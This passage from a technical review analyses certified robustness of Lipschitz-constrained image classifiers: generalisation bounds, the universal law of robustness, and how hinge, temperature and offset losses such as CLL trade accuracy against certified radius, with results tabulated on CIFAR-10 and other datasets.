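The term again depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound, which is the certified distance up to a constant. It also contains a factor for the size and shape of the weight matrices, and it shrinks as the training set grows. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Bartlett and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels had smaller margins, after dividing by the norms, than networks trained on the true labels.

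*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* turns a bound of this type around to argue that Lipschitz networks cannot reach large margins on all their training data. It uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified sample, 0 once the logit margin reaches τ, and a straight line in between. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of n training samples,

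average ramp loss in training ≥ P − 2R − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where P is the probability of misclassifying a new sample and R is the complexity of the ramp losses. A network set with low complexity has a higher lower bound, and the paper takes this to mean that its margin loss is hard to reduce.

That conclusion assumes that P stays the same while the complexity falls. The proof treats P as fixed but unknown. With n = 50,000, δ = 0.01 and R = 0.05, the training loss must be at least 0.08 if P is 20%. If P is 5%, the lower bound is −0.07, which is no restriction because the loss is never negative. The inequality prevents a low-capacity network from having a training loss far below its test error, but both can be low on an easy task.

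To connect complexity with the Lipschitz constant, the paper bounds R by

(K/τ) · (average length of the input vectors).

This bound requires the score to be zero for an all-zero input, since |f(x)| ≤ K‖x‖ fails otherwise. It also does not shrink as the training set grows, because it replaces each term of the sum with its largest possible size and so ignores the cancellation between random signs.

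For images, the bound is too loose to be useful. A CIFAR image with every value at 0.5 has length 27.7, so K = 1 and τ = 1 give R ≤ 27.7. But R cannot exceed 0.5 anyway, because the ramp loss lies between 0 and 1. The bound would improve on this limit only for τ above 55, and in the paper, no training image had a logit margin above 2.0.

The random-label experiment gives a more direct estimate of R. To match random signs perfectly, a network would need a loss of 1 on half the samples and 0 on the other half, which gives R = 0.5. The network trained with the hinge loss fitted almost all its arbitrary labels and certified 91% of them at 36/255. When τ is the logit margin that certifies this radius, the network could therefore come within about 0.05 of the maximum R. With R at 0.45, the lower bound on the training loss is positive only if the test error is above 90%, so the theorem does not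 constrain the training loss at practical sizes and this radius. At some larger radius, the network must fail to certify arbitrary labels, because two images with different labels cannot both have a certified radius greater than half the distance between them.

The paper cites the ceiling of 2.0 on the training margins as support for its theory, because the ceiling persisted even when a term in the loss rewarded larger margins more strongly. A ceiling could also arise because images from different classes are close together or because training is difficult, so it does not show that complexity is the cause. The logit annealing loss, which the paper bases on this argument, can be useful even if the bound does not explain why it works.

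### Noisy labels and the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, found a limit that depends on the size of the network. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n samples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

K ≥ √(n·d/p).

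A network needs only about n parameters to fit n labels at all, but about n·d parameters to fit them smoothly.

The law rests on three assumptions. First, the labels must contain noise, so that even the best possible prediction has a positive average squared error, and the network must fit the training labels with less error than that. Second, a small change to the parameters must change the output by only a limited amount. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the value of a Lipschitz function at a random input is rarely far from its average. For d-dimensional inputs and a function with Lipschitz constant K, the chance that the value differs from its average by more than t is at most about e^(−d·t²/K²), on a scale where inputs lie about 1 from their mean. Gaussian data have this property, and Bubeck and Sellke also allow mixtures of such distributions.

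A counting argument explains the formula. Fitting one noisy label requires the score to differ from its average by a fixed amount, so a single function with Lipschitz constant K fits n of them with probability roughly e^(−n·d/K²). A network with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit all n labels, p must be at least about n·d/K², so K must be at least about √(n·d/p).

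Rescaling does not get around the law, because the labels fix the output scale at ±1. Dividing a K-Lipschitz network by K makes it 1-Lipschitz but also shrinks its scores to ±1/K. The law limits the certified distance to about √(p/(n·d)).

Béthune and colleagues' memorizing network has about 4.3 million parameters, while n·d is 154 million. For a single ±1 score, the formula gives K ≥ 6 on the law's scale. If each pixel value typically differs from its average by 0.25, an image lies about 14 from the average image, so the law would permit a certified distance of about 14/6 = 2.3. The distances in the experiment were around 0.14 to 0.28. The estimate is crude, and the logarithmic factors weaken the limit further, but the parameter count clearly did not keep those distances small. The law also does not cover data with noise-free labels.

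### Distances between classes in image data

If images of different classes were extremely close together, no classifier could give them all a useful radius. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the two closest training images with different labels in each dataset, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Attack size in their tests |
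|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 |

In each case the distance is more than twice the attack size, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these images. Yang and colleagues concluded that robust networks lose accuracy because of the training methods, not the data.

The table gives the largest single difference between two images, which cannot be compared directly with a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (0.141). The Euclidean distance between two images is at least their largest single difference and, for images with 3,072 values, at most √3072 ≈ 55 times as large. The closest CIFAR-10 pair in the table is therefore between 0.212 and 11.7 apart in Euclidean distance. The lower figure would guarantee a radius of only 0.106 for every training image, less than the 0.141 used in the usual test.

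In the random-label experiment on CIFAR-100, the network certified 91% of the images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. By Leino and colleagues' argument, any two of these images with different labels are therefore more than 0.282 apart. Because the labels were random, about 99% of all pairs among these images have different labels, including many pairs from the same true class. At least for these images, a radius of 36/255 is compatible with almost any labelling.

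### A free boundary with limited distances

The two sides of the dispute are compatible, as a chessboard shows. Suppose its squares have side 0.1 and its colours are the classes. The signed distance to the nearest edge is a 1-Lipschitz function that classifies every point inside a square correctly, and the same construction works for squares of any size. But its score never exceeds 0.05, and no other function can certify more than that at the centre of a square. Béthune and colleagues are therefore right that the constraint does not restrict the boundary. Those who see a limit correctly point out that a finer boundary leaves less distance around it, and that a network of norm-limited ReLU layers may be able to certify only part of that distance.

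For photographs, the hard part is finding a boundary that also stays far from images outside the training set. More training data helps with this. The best CIFAR-10 network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reached 81.6% accuracy and certified 70.6% of test images at a radius of 36/255. With four million generated images added to the training set, a network of the same design reached 87.2% accuracy and certified 78.3%. The constraints on its layers had not changed, so they cannot have been the only limit on the first network's results.

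## What do the offset and the temperature control when the Lipschitz constant is fixed at one?

A 1-Lipschitz network can represent any boundary between separated classes, but training determines how far that boundary stays from the samples. Two common methods keep a layer's Lipschitz constant at one. The first computes an orthogonal weight matrix from unconstrained parameters. The second divides the weights by a bound on how much they can stretch a vector. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) applies the second method to each column of the matrix separately. The matrices end up nearly orthogonal even though the method doesn't require it, because other matrices shrink the outputs and make the loss harder to reduce.

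With K = 1, the score f equals the normalised score g. In the binary case, y·f(x) is the certified radius if the sample is correctly classified and the negative of the certified radius if it is misclassified. Training can no longer lower the loss by rescaling the network, so for a given network and training set, the loss alone sets the balance between accuracy and distance. Brau and colleagues describe losses for such networks as policies for allocating a fixed margin budget.

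### The hinge

The simplest of these losses is the hinge

max(0, m − y·f(x)),

where m is the target distance. With several classes, it becomes max(0, √2·m − M(x)). Every sample that falls short of the target pulls on the score with the same force, and a sample that meets the target does not pull at all. If the classes are at least 2m apart, a 1-Lipschitz function can bring the loss to zero.

The twenty samples from the discussion of cross-entropy show what happens when m is too large. The ten negative samples lie at −0.15, one positive sample lies at 0.15, and the other nine are at 1. The score is x − b, where b is the position of the boundary.

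| Target m | Boundary with the lowest hinge loss | Samples classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 19 |
| 2 | anywhere from −1 to 1.85 | 10 to 20 |

At m = 0.5, the ten negative samples outweigh the one nearby positive sample, so minimizing the loss moves the boundary past it. At m = 2, y·f(x) is below m for every sample wherever the boundary lies in this range, so the average loss is m minus the average of y·f(x). Moving the boundary then lowers the loss on one class by exactly as much as it raises the loss on the other. As a result, a perfect classifier has the same hinge loss as one that gives every sample the same label.

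### Why changing the temperature is the same as changing K

Cross-entropy with inverse temperature s is

log(1 + e^(−s·y·f(x))).

Only the product of the inverse temperature s and the Lipschitz constant K matters, so training a 1-Lipschitz network with inverse temperature s is the same problem as training an s-Lipschitz network with ordinary cross-entropy. The only practical difference is the size of the gradients, which grow with s. Béthune and colleagues compensate by halving the learning rate whenever they double s.

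The inverse temperature also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Distances between images are 256 times as large when pixel values range from 0 to 256 as when they range from 0 to 1, so s = 1 on the first scale corresponds to s = 256 on the second. Béthune and colleagues use both scales in different experiments. The usual default of s = 1 is therefore arbitrary, and they partly attribute the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to it.

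Béthune and colleagues prove that a 1-Lipschitz function, unlike an unconstrained network, can attain the lowest possible cross-entropy for any s. But that function doesn't necessarily make the fewest errors. In one of their examples, each class consists of a large cluster with 90% of its samples and a small one with 10%. The trained network treats the small clusters as noise when s is low and fits them when s is high.

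They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 at six values of s, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and no data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The last column gives its accuracy under an iterative gradient attack.

| s | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Under attack at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
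| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 36.9% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

The best s falls as the radius grows, from 2 at the smallest radius to 1 at the middle one and 0.5 at the largest. The network with s = 0.25 is worse than the one with s = 0.5 in every column.

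A lower s also makes the certificates tighter. At s = 8, the attack leaves 38.8% of the images correctly classified, but the network certifies only 2.0%. At s = 0.25, the two figures are 35.1% and 29.7%. A likely reason is that at high s a small score already gives a low loss, so using the full slope that the constraint allows would reduce the loss very little. Part of the gain in certified accuracy therefore comes from a steeper score around the same boundary rather than a boundary further away. Accuracy under attack is highest at s = 2.

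The accuracy gained from a high s depends on the amount of training data. When Béthune and colleagues trained on 2% of the images, accuracy was 37.8% at s = 8 and 38.5% at s = 1. With the full training set, accuracy was almost 12 percentage points higher at s = 8 than at s = 1.

### Adding an offset

Prach and Lampert combine a temperature with the offset from Lipschitz-margin training. Their loss subtracts an offset u from the true class's logit, divides all the logits by a temperature t = 1/s, applies softmax and cross-entropy, and multiplies the result by t. With two classes, this gives

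t · log(1 + e^((u − M(x))/t)).

An offset of u = √2·ε corresponds to a target distance of ε. The factor t in front keeps the slope of the loss with respect to M(x) below 1 at any temperature. As t approaches zero, the loss converges to the hinge max(0, u − M(x)). Prach and Lampert use u = √2, which corresponds to a distance of 1, and t = 1/4. They chose this t so that the gradient stays close to 1 while the logit margin is below 1/2. In the two-class formula, the slope at a margin of 1/2 is 0.975.

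For a single binary score, the same loss is

(1/s) · log(1 + e^(s·(ε − y·f(x)))).

Suppose the target is 0.5 and a sample has y·f(x) = 0.3. The hinge loss is 0.2, plain cross-entropy is 0.55, and the loss with an offset of 0.5 and s = 10 is 0.21. During training, the slope of the loss matters more than its value, because the slope determines how strongly the sample influences the score. The table gives the slope at three values of y·f(x): −0.2 (misclassified), 0.3 (correctly classified but inside the margin), and 0.8 (outside the margin). The cross-entropy losses are divided by s so that all slopes are on the same scale.

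| Loss | Slope at −0.2 | Slope at 0.3 | Slope at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, m = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, s = 1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Cross-entropy, s = 10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Offset 0.5, s = 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Offset 0.5, s = 10 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The offset sets the distance from the decision boundary beyond which a sample has little effect on training, and the temperature s sets how abruptly that effect drops. With plain cross-entropy and s = 1, the gradient differs little across the three positions. The gradient of a sample well outside the margin is still almost three quarters as large as that of a sample inside it. Raising s to 10 without an offset concentrates the loss on misclassified samples, and the sample at 0.3, which is correctly classified but short of the target distance, has almost no effect. Adding the offset extends the steep part of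 the loss from the decision boundary to the target distance. The gradient at 0.3 is then about 19 times as large as at 0.8.

The offset has little effect at very high or very low temperatures. At a very high temperature, the loss is almost a straight line, so its slope is the same with or without an offset. At a very low temperature, if every sample is well beyond the target, each sample's loss is close to e^(s·ε)·e^(−s·y·f(x))/s. The offset then multiplies all losses by the same factor, so it does not change which function is best.

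With more than two classes, the temperature t also determines how strongly the loss pushes down each wrong class's logit relative to the others. Suppose the highest wrong-class logit is 0.4 above the next. At t = 1/4, the loss pushes the higher one down about five times as hard as the other, while at t = 4 it pushes them down almost equally.

Prach and Lampert tested five settings on CIFAR-10 with the smallest of their networks.

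| Target distance | t | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

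The best target is larger than the test radius in every column. For a radius of 1 it is 4, and for 72/255 (0.282) it is 1. Successive settings differ by a factor of four, so the best ratio of target to radius remains uncertain. Most images cannot come close to a target of 16, because two images from different classes would have to be at least 32 apart, more than half the greatest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images (55.4).

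The experiment cannot separate the effects of the offset and the temperature, because both change by the same factor from row to row. Multiplying u and t by c gives the same loss, up to a constant factor, as leaving them unchanged and dividing the network's outputs by c. The rows are therefore equivalent to training with u = √2 and t = 1/4 and fixing the Lipschitz constant at 16, 4, 1, 1/4 and 1/16. Brau and colleagues say that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. The experiment by Béthune and colleagues is better evidence for this, because it changes only the temperature.

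### The most accurate classifier and the largest average certificate

Béthune and colleagues describe the best possible classifier at each end of the trade-off. At the accurate end, it is the signed distance f to the boundary of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate. No other classifier with the same error rate has larger certificates. An attacker who knows f can reach the boundary in one step by moving the input x a distance of |f(x)| in the direction that decreases |f| fastest. Nobody can construct f directly, because the Bayes classifier is unknown.

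At the other end, as s approaches zero, cross-entropy favours the 1-Lipschitz function that maximizes the average signed certificate, y·f(x), and so minimizes the loss −y·f(x). If the two classes are equally common, the maximum is half the Wasserstein distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the samples of one class would have to move to turn into those of the other. The maximizing function is called the Wasserstein discriminator, after a type of image generator that trains a network to estimate this distance.

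Béthune and colleagues use an example on a line to prove that this function can be a very poor classifier. Positive samples lie at 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 76, and negative samples at 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 79. Moving every positive sample 3 to the right turns one class into the other with the least total movement. To attain the maximum, the score must fall by 3 along each move. It can rise by at most 1 in the gap before the next positive sample, so it falls by at least 2 from each positive sample to the next. The classifier therefore labels almost everything on the left positive and almost everything on the right negative.

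| | Signed distance function | Wasserstein discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 40 samples | 100% | at most 55% |
| Average of y·f(x) | 0.55 | 1.5 |

Béthune and colleagues put the discriminator's highest accuracy at 52.5%, or 21 of the 40 samples, but a score that rises by 1 in the gap where it changes sign gets 22 right. With more samples in the same pattern, the accuracy approaches 50%. The signed distance function classifies every sample correctly, but most of its certificates are only 0.5, half the distance between neighbours from opposite classes. The discriminator has certificates of up to 20.5, which are valid because the predicted label stays the same over that distance, even at the negative samples in between, which the discriminator misclassifies.

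When the classes are equally common, adding a constant to the score also leaves the average of y·f(x) unchanged, even if the constant is large enough to give every input the same label. The loss −y·f(x) therefore does not determine where the boundary lies, just as the hinge with m = 2 did not for the twenty samples.

### Rewards for extra distance

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, combine the Wasserstein loss with the hinge. Their hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, named after the theorem that links the Wasserstein distance to 1-Lipschitz functions, is

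−y·f(x) + α·max(0, m − y·f(x)).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score has magnitude 1 + α for a sample short of the target and 1 for a sample beyond it. With α = 0, only the Wasserstein loss remains. As α grows, the gradient beyond the target becomes negligible by comparison, and the loss behaves like the hinge. Between these limits, samples that miss the target have more influence, but unlike the plain hinge, the loss keeps decreasing as the other samples move farther past the target.

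In the example with 40 samples and m = 0.5, the signed distance function has an average loss of −0.55 whatever α is, since every sample meets the target. The most accurate Wasserstein discriminator has an average loss of −1.5 + 4.5·α, because its many misclassified samples are far from the target. The signed distance function has the lower loss when α exceeds about 0.21.

The first term requires a bound on K. Without one, the network could lower −y·f(x) forever by scaling up its outputs, and Béthune and colleagues note that training then diverges. For several classes, they replace y·f(x) with the logit margin M(x). In their experiments, this gave higher robust accuracy and shorter training time than treating each class as a separate binary problem. The network that memorized random CIFAR-100 labels and certified 91% of them used this loss with α = 256, so the gradient with respect to M(x)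 was 257 times as large for a sample inside the margin as for one outside.

Singla, Singla and Feizi add a margin bonus to cross-entropy for a similar purpose. A simple version subtracts γ·max(0, M(x)) from the loss, where γ is a small positive weight. For every correctly classified sample, the loss then falls at a rate of at least γ as the margin grows, however far the sample is from the boundary. The bonus does not affect misclassified samples. In the figures that Prach and Lampert compiled in 2022, the network by Singla and colleagues reached 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified 63.0% of the images at 36/255 and 35.5% at 108/255. Prach and Lampert's largest network reached 71.6% accuracy and certified 64.0% and 49.0%. The two networks also have different layers, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the loss.

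### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

Béthune and colleagues (2022) compared the hinge, hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein and cross-entropy losses by training the same small 1-Lipschitz network (0.4 million parameters) many times on CIFAR-10 with different settings of each loss. When they plotted each run's accuracy against its certified accuracy at 36/255, the best runs lay along one curve, on which higher accuracy comes with lower certified accuracy. Changing the settings of any of the three losses moves the network along this curve.

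With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small network of this type reached 88.2% validation accuracy without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout. The temperature experiment reached only 62.8%, but it used a different network and no data augmentation. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore does not in itself keep accuracy on photographs low. However, the 88.2% is ordinary rather than certified accuracy, so it does not establish that a network can be this accurate and also guarantee a useful radius.

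In a separate experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, Béthune and colleagues changed the temperature s during training. They kept it constant for 200 passes through the data, then gradually doubled or halved it over another 200. A network's final position on the curve depended on the final value of s and hardly at all on its initial value. Two networks that ended at s = 2, one having started at 1 and the other at 4, had validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2% and gave the same prediction for 93.5% of the validation images. A single training run with a changing temperature could therefore replace a search over many values, although networks with a high s needed more time to settle.

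Larger networks shifted the whole curve towards higher accuracy and larger certificates. Béthune and colleagues therefore recommend comparing architectures by their curves, since a single run cannot show whether a network is better or was merely trained with a different loss setting.

### A hinge that failed because K was not yet one

All these losses assume that K is 1 during training as well as afterwards. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network for which this assumption did not hold. Each neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector, which is the largest absolute difference in any coordinate. The network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and its certified radius is M(x)/2.

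The largest difference depends on only one coordinate at a time, so almost all gradients are zero and training is difficult. The original training method replaced it with the ℓp norm, a smoother distance that adds up the p-th powers of all the differences and takes the p-th root. Training began with p = 8 and raised p to about 1,000, where the ℓp norm nearly equals the largest difference.

The smoother network is not 1-Lipschitz. A layer with d inputs can have a Lipschitz constant of up to d^(1/p) in the ℓ∞ norm. For a six-layer network with 3,072 pixel values as input and 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer, the bound at p = 8 is

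3072^(1/8) · 5120^(5/8) ≈ 568.

At p = 1,000 the bound is only about 1.05. Zhang and colleagues found in experiments that the early bound was relatively tight, so the network's actual Lipschitz constant was close to it.

The original method used a hinge loss that required a logit margin of 80/255, although certifying the test radius of 8/255 takes a margin of 16/255 when the Lipschitz constant K is 1. Early in training, when K was 568, a margin of 80/255 guaranteed a distance of less than a tenth of one brightness level, so a sample could meet the requirement while lying almost on the decision boundary. By the end, K was close to 1 and the same requirement was too strict. Only 1.62% of the training images met it, and much longer training did not raise the share above 2.5%. For the rest, the loss was linear in the margin, so minimizing it meant maximizing their average margin, regardless of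 the target. Lowering the requirement did not help, and at 48/255 or less, certified accuracy fell even on the training images.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the hinge loss with a weighted sum of two losses. The first is cross-entropy with an adjustable scale, which keeps enlarging the margin however steep the network is. The second is a modified hinge that focuses on the certified radius of correctly classified images. The weight of the cross-entropy falls to zero as p rises, so the modified hinge makes up most of the loss once K is close to 1. With the same architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%.

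They had also proved that a two-layer network of this type can certify every training image at 8/255 if it has one hidden neuron per image. The low certified accuracy on the training set was therefore a failure of training, not a limit of this type of network.

The 40.06% is not comparable with the certified accuracies at 36/255 in the other experiments. A perturbation of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm can change every pixel value by 8 brightness levels, so its Euclidean length can reach 1.74, about twelve times 36/255.

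## Can a loss keep the margin fixed while the Lipschitz constant grows?

The hinge loss for ℓ∞-distance networks failed because it required a fixed output margin while K fell from about 568 to nearly 1 during training. A loss can avoid this by dividing the score by the current K at every step, which keeps the required input distance the same as K changes. Losch and colleagues do this in their Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss (CLL), which also lets the user choose how steep the loss is in units of input distance. They also argue that larger Lipschitz constants make networks more accurate and easier to certify, but this claim is harder to establish.

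### From two points to a steepness

The derivation starts from a logistic function of adjustable width σ, h(z/σ) = 1/(1 + e^(−z/σ)), where z is a signed distance from the decision boundary. The edges of the margin are at −ε and +ε. The user picks a small probability p and requires the function to equal p at −ε and 1 − p at +ε. The inverse of the logistic function is h⁻¹(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), so the two requirements are

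−ε/σ = h⁻¹(p) and ε/σ = h⁻¹(1 − p).

Subtracting the first from the second gives the formula in the paper,

σ = 2ε/(h⁻¹(1 − p) − h⁻¹(p)).

The two terms in the denominator differ only in sign, so the inverse temperature is

s = 1/σ = log((1 − p)/p)/ε.

For ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, log 999 is 6.91 and s is 46. For p = 10⁻¹², s is 184.

The remaining steps put the normalised score g = f/K in place of z and subtract the target distance ε. The loss for one sample becomes

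log(1 + e^(−s·(y·g(x) − ε))),

and training adds a small penalty λK². Apart from the penalty, this is the logistic loss with offset εK, except that s has replaced K as the factor in front of the excess distance. Training used to find that factor along with the weights, and now the user sets it. Rescaling the network changes neither g nor s, so it no longer affects the loss.

The offset shifts the logistic function, so a sample at its target has probability 0.5 and a sample on the decision boundary has probability p. The table gives the values for ε = 0.15.

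| y·g(x) | Probability of the true label, p = 0.001 | Loss, p = 0.001 | Loss, p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 55.3 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 27.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.999 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

Losch and colleagues call p the slack, because a larger p reduces the penalty for violations. The user thus controls the penalty, as with the constant C in the soft-margin SVM. The offset applies only during training, and certification uses the network's own logits.

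### Several classes

Softmax does not change if the same number is subtracted from every logit. Losch and colleagues use this to subtract the true class's logit from all of them, which leaves a set of pairwise differences, and they divide each difference by its own Lipschitz constant K_iy. The resulting loss is

log(1 + the sum over all rivals i of e^(s·(2ε − (f_y − f_i)/K_iy))).

The image from the comparison of Lipschitz-margin training with GloRo has logits (3.0, 2.0, 0.5) and pairwise constants 2.4 and 2.8, so its certified distances from the two rivals are 0.42 and 0.89. With ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, s is 9.2 and the loss is 5.38, nearly all of it from the closer rival. Doubling all the network's outputs leaves this loss unchanged but raises the loss of Lipschitz-margin training from 1.05 to 1.22. Halving the Lipschitz constants while keeping the logits the same lowers the loss from 5.38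 to 1.73.

The offset in this formula is 2ε, although it is ε in the binary loss. Losch and colleagues describe 2ε as the width of the margin, counting ε on each side of the boundary. But with two classes, (f_y − f_i)/K_iy is already the certified radius, so a sample reaches a probability of 0.5 only at a radius of 2ε. Halving the printed offset gives a target radius of ε.

### What p does to the steepness

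The paper describes the Lipschitz constant of the network with its loss as "inversely proportional to the slack p" and gives it as 1/σ. But the relation to p is logarithmic, so lowering p by a factor of a billion, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹², multiplies s by only four.

The formula also fails at p = 0.5, where s is zero and every sample has the same loss. Above 0.5, s is negative and the loss rewards wrong answers. Yet Losch and colleagues report experiments with p as high as 0.8. These values make sense if p/2 replaces p in the formula, which gives s = log((2 − p)/p)/ε. In this version, p is the total probability outside the margin, half of it on each side. The last column of the table lists the constants from a series of runs with ε = 0.15 in Losch's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations* (2024).

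| p | s from the printed formula | s with p/2 in place of p | Reported constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.6 | −2.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | −9.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The other reported constants also fit the second formula, with two exceptions. A pair of CIFAR-10 networks with a listed p of 0.15 has a constant of 11.6, which fits the printed formula. In the main two moons experiment, the stated p of 10⁻¹² gives an s below 190 with either formula, but the reported constant is 235.3, which corresponds to a p of about 10⁻¹⁵. s is therefore more reliable than p for comparing experiments.

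### Two Lipschitz constants

"Large Lipschitz constant" can refer here to either K, the bound for the network itself, or s, the bound on how fast the argument of the logistic function can change with the input. In GloRo the two are equal because its logistic function has a fixed width of 1 and no division by K.

With CLL, K is close to arbitrary. Losch and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, 4C3F (four convolutional and three fully connected layers) and 6C2F (six and two). K was 72 for the first and 709 for the second, but s was 11.6 for both. The networks certified 61.4% and 61.3% of the test images, respectively, at a radius of 36/255. Dividing the second network's logits by 709 would give a network with K = 1 and the same predictions and certified radii. Only s can affect accuracy, so any benefit of a large K must come from a large s.

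### Two moons

Losch and colleagues used the two-moons data to test whether a fixed s repairs GloRo's overly smooth boundary. They drew 2,000 points with uniform noise inside circles of radius 0.1, which leaves the two crescents exactly 0.3 apart. They trained the same seven-layer network with each loss for 1,000 passes through the data. With CLL, they lowered p from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² because training converged faster that way. By the printed formula, this schedule raises s from 46 to about 180 within the first third of training.

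The results, which Losch lists for four targets, are as follows.

| Target ε | GloRo, certified | GloRo, K | CLL, certified | CLL, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 145.0 | 100% | 352.9 |
| 0.15 | 96.5% | 12.8 | 100% | 235.3 |
| 0.20 | 92.9% | 11.8 | 98.6% | 176.5 |
| 0.25 | 80.1% | 4.0 | 94.5% | 141.2 |

GloRo's K drops from 145 to 12.8 as soon as some samples miss the target, as expected if K acts as a learned inverse temperature. CLL's s falls only in proportion to 1/ε. At the two largest targets, which not every sample in the data can meet, CLL loses much less certified accuracy than GloRo.

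The dissertation also contains runs with less steep versions of CLL at ε = 0.15. These certified 90.2% of the samples with s = 3.4, 98.8% with s = 13.0, 99.7% with s = 35.3, and 99.9% with s = 66.0. At s = 3.4, the boundary consisted of a few nearly straight pieces. A low s therefore reduces the certified share on data that a network can separate with the full margin. But the final steepness doesn't fully explain GloRo's shortfall, because GloRo ended at 12.8 and certified 2.3 percentage points less than the CLL run at 13.0. One possible reason is that GloRo's K also varies during training, whereas CLL's s follows a schedule.

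The 1-Lipschitz networks did worse than either. They certified between 75.8% and 87.5% of the samples, depending on depth and on the weight of a margin bonus like the one Singla and colleagues add to cross-entropy.

| Weight of the margin bonus | 3 layers | 7 layers | 25 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 79.3% | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| 1.0 | 75.8% | 78.6% | 78.7% |

Increasing the depth from 7 to 25 layers hardly helped, which suggests that network size was not the obstacle. The bonus made results worse at every depth, probably because it also rewards samples already far from the boundary. The reported constant of these networks was 2.0, and CLL, with a constant of 3.4, did nearly as badly. A low inverse temperature is therefore enough to explain the failure. Training the same 1-Lipschitz networks with a larger inverse temperature would have tested this explanation,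 but the experiment varied only depth and bonus.

### Photographs

On image data, Losch and colleagues replaced the loss in existing training programs with CLL and chose ε and p to match or exceed the original method's ordinary accuracy. The CLL figures are averages over nine random seeds. Each table cell gives the result for the original loss first and for CLL second. The constant in the last column is K for GloRo, s for CLL, and the reported constant of the network and loss together for the other methods.

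| Test set | Network | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4C3F (GloRo) | 77.4% → 77.3% | 59.6% → 61.4% | 24.8% → 29.1% | 7.4 → 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipConv-20 | 76.3% → 77.4% | 62.6% → 64.2% | 36.0% → 36.7% | 5.6 → 14.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPL-XL | 78.5% → 78.8% | 64.4% → 65.9% | 33.0% → 38.1% | 1.4 → 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL-XL | 73.3% → 73.0% | 65.8% → 65.5% | 51.3% → 51.0% | 6.7 → 10.6 |
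| CIFAR-100 | CPL-XL | 47.8% → 47.9% | 33.4% → 36.3% | 12.6% → 21.5% | 1.6 → 7.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8C2F (GloRo) | 39.5% → 39.8% | 23.9% → 25.9% | 9.0% → 10.7% | 3.9 → 10.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipConv-20 | 31.7% → 32.6% | 21.0% → 26.0% | 7.5% → 15.5% | 6.4 → 11.6 |

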